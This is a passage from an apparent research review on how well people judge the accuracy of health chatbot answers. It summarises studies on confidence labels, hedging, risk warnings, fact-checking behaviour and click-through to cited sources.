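One HealthTap question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. The AI answer was that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. This answer doesn't contradict itself or common sense, and its caution makes it sound balanced, so a reader would have to know what the surgery is for to see the problem.

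The two studies probably disagree largely because their readers needed to know different things. Many adults have had heartburn or looked after a feverish child and can compare a chatbot's advice with that experience, but few know anything about lung surgery. The health workers in India had a similar advantage because their training had covered the official guidelines. Some errors are evident from the text itself, like the contradiction in Anderl and colleagues' appendicitis text, but many medical errors aren't.

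A much larger experiment found that people often miss simple errors too. In June 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each topic had a correct version and an incorrect one:

- The incorrect gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight. Snake plants need little water and no direct sun.
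- The incorrect mathematical answer worked out an object's acceleration by multiplying the force by the mass, when it should have divided.
- The incorrect medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day for labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The correct dose was 100 mg.

People rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the incorrect ones 3.63, a gap of less than 4% of the scale's range. The gap in the study of 15 replies was 2.0 points, a third of its scale's range, but that study measured trust rather than perceived accuracy.

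Few people would know the right dose, so it isn't surprising that participants missed the wrong one. But many people learn the formula for acceleration at school, and the gap still did not differ significantly between the three topics among the roughly 4,100 people who saw some signal of the chatbot's confidence. Knowledge seems to help only if people remember it when they need it. Each participant also saw only one answer, so nothing prompted them to compare answers.

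At first, participants who had seen a correct answer trusted the chatbot only 0.08 standard deviations more than those who had seen an incorrect one. The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right and asked again how much they would trust the chatbot. This time the difference was 1.9 standard deviations. So people cared a great deal about accuracy, but most couldn't tell for themselves whether an answer was right.

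People may overestimate their ability to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In a separate survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots, Warren and colleagues found that 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's responses. The survey didn't test whether they could, but the experiment drew on a similar population.

### Confidence labels and source icons

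A signal beside an answer might help people who can't judge the answer from its content. Warren and colleagues tested several signals in the same experiment. Some participants saw a high- or low-confidence label, others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), and others saw icons for the answer's sources. One version combined the icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". A control group saw only the answer.

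The confidence signals appeared on correct and incorrect answers alike, so they did not indicate which answers were right. People still rated answers with high confidence as more accurate (3.77) than those with low confidence (3.62). This effect was almost exactly as large as the effect of correctness, and the two did not interact significantly. An incorrect answer with high confidence should therefore seem about as accurate to people as a correct answer with low confidence.

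A perfectly reliable confidence label would help, but perhaps not much. If every correct answer were labeled high confidence and every incorrect one low confidence, and people responded as they did in the experiment, the gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers would double, but only to about 0.3 points out of 5. Users might pay more attention to the label once they learned that it was reliable, which the experiment couldn't test with a single screenshot.

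Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what a confidence label means. The researchers interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, who variously took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

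Source icons led to slightly higher initial trust than percentages did, but Warren and colleagues don't report that any signal widened the gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers. The icons were part of a screenshot, so participants couldn't open the sources and compare them with the answer. The experiment therefore tested whether the presence of sources reassures people, but it didn't test whether reading them helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

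People were more sceptical of medical answers whatever signal they saw. Whether a question was about medicine or a houseplant affected initial trust about three times as much as whether the answer was correct. This scepticism may be sensible, because a wrong dose can do more harm than wrong advice about a plant. But people marked down the correct dose as well, so their scepticism didn't make them noticeably better at finding the medical error.

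The signals' effects on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. This is weak evidence about how useful the signals are in practice, because someone who knows the truth doesn't need a confidence label, and real users seldom find out straight away. The more useful finding is that trust fell further when an answer given with high confidence turned out to be wrong than it would have without that assurance, so a developer who adds unreliable labels could lose trust that the chatbot would otherwise have kept.

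More detailed uncertainty signals have not solved the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared LLM responses, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

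Highlighting individual words made people agree with the LLM more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three reliably improved accuracy.

This may be because the researchers scored each word by the probability the model had assigned to it when writing the response. That probability measures how predictable the word was to the model, not whether the claim is true. A model that has learned a false claim may assign high probabilities to the words that state it, and a reader could take the lack of red as a sign that the sentence is safe to trust.

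Longer explanations can also give false reassurance. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that these explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers but no better at telling which were likely to be correct. This is some evidence that sounding thorough raises trust without widening the trust gap, which the experiments on competent chatbots left unresolved.

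Labels that name the author also don't show whether an answer is correct, though they may be worth having for the sake of honesty. In an online survey of 142 people, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) presented health information written by professionals or by an LLM, and sometimes deliberately mislabeled it. People trusted the LLM's text more than the professionals' text, but they also trusted text labeled "human" more than text labeled "AI", regardless of who wrote it. In the HealthTap study, people likewise trusted the accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them.

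### Teaching people about the risks

Zhou and colleagues tried to teach people what can go wrong, instead of adding a signal to each answer. In their experiment with 500 US adults, 116 saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Some people read about risks specific to health and others about the general risks of LLMs. Half the versions also explained how LLMs work, for instance that they generate text by probability and can't always trace a claim to its source.

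Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with replies from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), and rated how much they trusted LLMs for health information.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Usual disclaimer | Risk cards | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in LLMs for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 | −0.45 | Yes |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 | −0.14 | No |

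The cards lowered every aspect of trust the researchers measured, including belief in the chatbot's competence and willingness to follow its advice. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining how LLMs work made no significant difference. People answered soon after reading a series of warnings and may have given lower ratings partly because they thought the researchers expected them to. Nobody knows how long the effect would last.

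The researchers had hoped that people would also become more confident about when to rely on an LLM, but that didn't happen. Participants' comments suggest why. Many concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few described what they would verify or how. One admitted that some of the examples had seemed fine until they read the card's explanation of the problem, and participants would have no such explanation when they came across new errors.

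The cards' effect varied with what people already knew about AI. Among those who saw only the usual disclaimer, the people who did worst on a two-question test about AI trusted LLMs the most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards brought this group closer to people who knew more. Only those who knew more became more confident after reading the cards. These results are exploratory and come from several tests, so they need confirmation. Some doubt may be more useful than added confidence for someone who knows little about LLMs but is very sure when to use them.

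For each of five kinds of task, Zhou and colleagues also subtracted people's comfort with a traditional search engine from their comfort with an LLM, then measured how much the cards changed this difference.

| Task | Effect of the cards on comfort with LLMs relative to search | *P* value |
|---|---|---|
| Managing daily life with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | 0.008 |
| Answering medical questions | −0.29 | 0.006 |
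| Therapeutic mental health support | −0.25 | 0.055 |
| Healthy lifestyle guidance | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | 0.60 |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred LLMs to search in every group, with or without the cards. LLMs did worst relative to search on medical questions. These differences may help explain why people in the earlier surveys trusted the two tools about equally overall. They also suggest that warnings about factual errors have little effect on people who want company, since accuracy has little to do with why they like the chatbot.

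### Less trust is not the same as better judgement

Lower trust protects people from wrong answers, but it also leads them to reject right ones. Suppose a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 answers people will reject one more wrong answer and nine more right ones. If it is right half the time, they will reject five more of each. In both cases, the gap between people's trust in right answers and their trust in wrong ones stays the same. As chatbots improve, a general warning therefore makes people reject more right answers for each wrong one.

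Extra caution may still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does far more harm than ignoring a right one. Someone who ignores correct advice about a labetalol dose will probably ask a pharmacist, while someone who follows wrong advice may take five times too much. For a question about dry eyes, extra caution could easily do more harm than good.

The risk cards clearly lowered trust. It is unknown whether they also widened the gap between trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones, because participants didn't judge separate sets of each. The effect of the general warning banner on mock Google results is also uncertain. The extra scepticism about medicine lowered trust in correct and incorrect answers about equally.

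An earlier experiment offers better evidence that a warning can widen the gap. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions, and they could use any other source. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal one, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

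People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The higher accuracy means that the trust gap must have widened, because of how the experiment worked. With yes-or-no questions, a person is right either by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one. Since half the AI's answers were wrong, and *r* and *w* are again the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept,

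user accuracy = ½*r* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*r* − *w*)

The last term is half the trust gap. If hedges had lowered *r* and *w* by the same amount, people would have agreed with the AI less often but got just as many questions right. Accuracy rose, so agreement with wrong answers must have fallen more than agreement with right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the improvement to less overreliance on wrong answers, although some overreliance remained.

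People couldn't have used the hedges to tell which answers were wrong, because the hedges were placed at random. A likely explanation is that the hedges made people think again or look elsewhere. People who check an answer elsewhere will usually find support for it if it is right, and may discover the mistake if it is wrong. If so, hedges might help much less when people have no other source to consult, or no time to consult one.

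The word highlighting had a different effect in a similar experiment, where the LLM was also wrong half the time. With highlighting, people agreed with the LLM more often but were not reliably more accurate. This suggests that they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, with little change in how well they told them apart, though a study of 192 people could have missed a small change.

A chatbot could improve on random hedging by saying "I'm not sure" mainly when it is likely to be wrong. But Kim and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs are often overconfident and that their hedges match their accuracy poorly. Users who got used to hearing "I'm not sure" might then assume that answers without it were safe, and trust the chatbot's most confident mistakes even more.

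## Do people check a chatbot's answer as much as a search result?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, answers that began with "I'm not sure" probably helped because they led people to look elsewhere. Most chatbot answers include no such cue, so people have to decide for themselves whether to check.

A page of links makes some checking almost unavoidable. People have to choose a site before they can read much of an answer, so they see its name next to several others and may notice a disagreement without looking for one. Opening a second page takes one more click. But a chatbot's reply is complete when it arrives. To check it, someone has to have some doubt, pick out a claim, find a source that covers it and compare the two, all after getting what they came for. There are also many claims to choose from, with an average of about 13 per AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' sample.

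### What people say they do

In their 2024 survey, Yun and Bickmore asked people whether they had cross-checked the health information they got from each source over the past year, and whether they had followed it.

| Source | Users | Checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
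| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| LLM chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |

The chatbot percentages represent 12 people for checking and 30 for following. They fit a total of 62, so one of the 63 users probably skipped the questions. With so few people, the true rate of checking could be from about 11% to 31%, and the true rate of following from about 36% to 61%. The 30-point difference in checking between chatbots and search engines is still too large to attribute to chance. The difference in following is much less certain and could be as small as one or two points.

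Chatbot users did little checking, but they also followed the advice less than search engine users did, which suggests they didn't trust it blindly. Perhaps they saw no point in checking advice they never meant to act on. They were also less likely to ask the questions that most need checking. For example, 27% of chatbot users had asked about a medicine, compared with 51% of search engine users.

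The wording of the questions may also explain some of the pattern. They covered a whole year, and someone who used Google every week had many more chances to check or follow something than someone who tried ChatGPT twice. Light use would lower both chatbot figures.

The most worrying group is people who follow advice without checking it. Yun and Bickmore don't report its size, but their totals set limits on it. Even if everyone who checked a chatbot's information also followed it, 18 other users (29%) must have followed it unchecked. The maximum is 48%. For search engines, the same calculation gives a range of 14% to 51%. The chatbot range falls entirely within that one, so the survey can't show which tool's users more often acted on unchecked advice.

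Health apps and voice assistants, which also tend to give a single answer, had even lower rates of checking than chatbots. This fits the idea that giving a single answer discourages checking, though only 24 people had used a voice assistant. People most often checked search engine results by consulting a health professional (40 of the 132 methods they described). None of the 16 methods described for chatbots involved a professional, and most were a Google search or a visit to a reputable health site.

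### Four questions with both tools on the screen

In the 2025 study *Blending Queries and Conversations*, 22 participants, mostly young and well educated, answered four yes-or-no questions about treatments using a chat system and a web search engine side by side. The researchers recorded what participants did and asked them to think aloud. The chat system ran on GPT-3.5 and showed no sources. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials.

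| Does it work? | Correct answer | Right before searching | Right after | Confidence before (1 to 7) | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealants for tooth decay | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Melatonin for jet lag | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Antioxidants for female subfertility | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Traction for low back pain | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Overall, 61.4% of the final answers were right, compared with 65% in an earlier study that used the same questions and an ordinary search engine. With only 88 answers, a difference that small could easily be chance, so there is no clear sign that adding a chatbot helped or harmed accuracy.

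People's final answer was "yes" 76 times out of 88, so they did very well when the treatment worked and very badly when it didn't. On the two treatments that don't work, their answers were less accurate after they looked things up than before, but they were far more confident in them. Perhaps web pages and chatbot answers both focus on what a treatment might do and rarely include a plain statement that it doesn't work.

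Eight participants switched from search to chat, 12 times in all, when their searches were unsuccessful. They seldom left the chat out of dissatisfaction with a reply, because the chatbot always gave an answer.

Participants who went back to web search did so mainly to verify the chatbot's answers, but they often didn't check them at all. They relied on the chat alone in 17 tasks and tried to verify the answer in only one, by asking the chatbot which studies supported it. That participant got the question right, but GPT-3.5 could have invented the studies. When participants used only web search, they considered where the information came from in 16 of 26 tasks. One participant was bothered that the chat gave no source and laughed about being unable to verify the answer, but decided to trust it "100%".

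People who used both tools for a question got 47% right, compared with 77% for search alone and 76% for chat alone. They mostly used both on the two questions that nearly everyone found hard, and that alone would have lowered their score to about 51%, so the gap doesn't show that combining the tools misled them. The same problem affects the study's finding that checking had almost no correlation with being right (0.03). If people check most when a question is hard, checkers will look less accurate than they would if everyone were compared on equally hard questions.

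### A starting point, then Google

In the summer and autumn of 2024, Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people in the north-eastern United States look up whether the herb St John's wort treats depression (*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, 2025). Participants also researched a question of their own, such as whether to take statins or how to treat a jellyfish sting. They used Google first, then ChatGPT, then Alexa.

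Most participants liked ChatGPT's format, and 23 of the 27 praised its speed or organisation, but two-thirds worried that it cited no sources. These views were compatible because many treated its answer as a starting point, taking keywords from it for a Google search or a summary to bring to a doctor. "Would I just trust this answer? No," one said. "But this would be a really good start." This may explain why Yun and Bickmore found that people followed chatbots' advice at a low rate. Someone who uses a chatbot to find better search terms hasn't followed its advice, and may credit the final answer to Google.

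Participants judged credibility by familiar signs, such as a government or hospital website, a reference to studies, or evidence that a human had been involved. They said they would check more when the problem was serious. About half also trusted an answer more if it matched something they had already seen or heard. Everyone used Google first, so ChatGPT's answers were especially likely to sound familiar. Such a match may not be independent confirmation, because ChatGPT may have learned from the same pages that Google had just shown them, and repetition makes even false claims feel truer.

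No participant reported stopping at Google's AI Overview, and five said they skipped it. But they talked through their choices with a researcher beside them, who kept asking whether they trusted what they saw. The researchers had recruited them through acquaintances, and ten had never used an LLM. Both ChatGPT and AI Overviews have since added links to sources, which would address the most common complaint.

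### Some people always check and others never do

*The Decision to Verify* tracked checking more precisely, but it used general-knowledge questions instead of health questions. Its 199 participants answered six questions with help from a chatbot that searched the web and linked to its sources. The researchers arranged for half the chatbot's answers to be wrong. A button below the chat opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

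Of the participants, 82 looked at pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check other pages, but whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference (*p* = 0.92). Participants checked more when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot, but they weren't good at guessing which questions were hard, and their suspicion led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

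Checking is most useful when people check wrong answers more often than right ones. People who check at random catch errors only in proportion to how many answers they check. If a third of users never check, those users catch none of the errors in the answers they get, however many links the chatbot provides.

Visiting more ordinary web pages didn't predict more correct answers. The researchers chose questions on which websites disagree, so this result probably understates the value of a web search for a simple health question. People who consulted other AI tools more often did get more answers right. But each person did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual, so it may just be that more careful people use them more. A second chatbot is also a weaker check outside the experiment, because it may get the same question wrong. The researchers chose which wrong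 answers people saw, whereas Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that different LLMs failed on some of the same health questions.

A warm version of the chatbot, with emojis and enthusiasm, didn't significantly change how often people checked its answers, but they agreed with it more when it was wrong (*p* = 0.03). They may have found conflicting answers and chosen the friendlier one.

These participants had agreed to install tracking software, and many others dropped out when asked to install it. They also earned a small bonus for accuracy and had a search button in front of them, so they had more reason to check answers than people do at home.

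### How often people open the sources

People hardly use the links inside a chatbot's answer, though these should make checking nearly as easy as it is on a results page. In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot's links made up about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited, so even people keen to check preferred to run a new search. In Degachi and colleagues' much smaller experiment on coffee and heart health, two-thirds of participants opened no links.

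The figures are similar for Google, where Pew found that people clicked a source in an AI summary on only 1% of visits. People also clicked ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same browsing records and tested whether the kind of search could explain this difference. It remained after they accounted for the length and phrasing of each search and for each person's habits.

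People were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%). The researchers counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds, so these figures could include people who turned to ask a relative. The 1% figure may be slightly low, because it covers only the first three sources in each summary.

A randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite gives better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%, and users were no more satisfied.

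These records all cover searches in general. Wardle and colleagues' participants said they checked serious health questions more carefully, so the click rate for a worrying symptom may be well above 1%. But people often describe themselves as more careful than they are, so these self-reports don't establish that the rate is higher.

### What they would find there

A reader who did open the sources under a health summary would usually find that they supported it. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in health summaries, the highest share of any topic, though they tested only 74 such summaries. Their figure of 11% unsupported claims across all topics may be too high, because they couldn't read the social media pages that some summaries cited. If those pages supported every claim in doubt, the figure would fall to about 5%.

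Other systems may do worse. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several LLMs with web access, which found that in 50 to 90% of cases the cited sources did not fully support the answer. Xu and colleagues used a different test, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

If 95% of claims hold up, someone who checks one or two will probably find nothing wrong and may stop checking, like the woman in Pakistan who confirmed a single answer about menstrual health and assumed the rest were correct. She would have been right most of the time, but someone who stops checking will miss the few errors that checking is meant to catch.

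The sources cited in health summaries are fairly good. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.74, compared with 0.65 for all the links on the first page of results. About 11% of the cited health links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 27% of the links on the page. However, people don't read the whole page. Across all topics, the top result alone scored slightly higher than the summary's sources (0.78 and 0.74), so someone who clicks only the first link gets a source that is typically no less credible by this measure. The scores rate whole websites, not the medical accuracy of a page.

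Readers who check a chatbot's answer against a page it cites may also be comparing one AI-written text with another. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four generative search engines and ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text. The program classified about 16% of the sources as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate.

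### Search users skim too

Few search engine users open five pages and weigh them up, so a comparison with chatbot users shouldn't assume that they do. Half of the search engine users in Yun and Bickmore's survey didn't report checking what they found. The paper also cites a 2013 survey in which 35% of Americans had used the internet to diagnose a condition, and 35% of those had never confirmed the result with a clinician.

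According to Pew Research Center, about two-thirds of all Google searches ended with the person searching again or going to a site that wasn't in the results. Even when Google showed no AI summary, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits. Many of those searches needed no checking, but the low click rate suggests that people seldom compare results carefully. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, people who used only web search checked whether sources agreed in just 5 of 26 tasks.

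Search results can also sway people who think they are judging for themselves. Studies cited in that paper found that reordering results changed people's beliefs. They also found that featured snippets, the short extracts Google showed above its links long before AI Overviews, shifted attitudes without people noticing. Checking a site's name is quick, but it fails when a reputable page is out of date or a poor one looks official.

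Less browsing also doesn't always lead to worse decisions, since checking a correct answer only takes extra time. *The Decision to Verify* describes a 2025 study in which people had to choose the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and chose just as well.

The difference in checking between chatbot and search users is therefore smaller than the contrast between blind belief and careful research, but it still exists. Kim and colleagues' medical experiment included a group who answered the questions without AI and could look up whatever they liked. According to *The Decision to Verify*, people who saw AI answers did significantly less fact-checking than this group and got fewer questions right. Looking things up improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the group without AI. The AI in that experiment was wrong half the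 time, probably far more often than a current chatbot would be, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller now. The drop in checking may be just as large, though, since people in the browser-tracking experiment checked right and wrong answers equally often.
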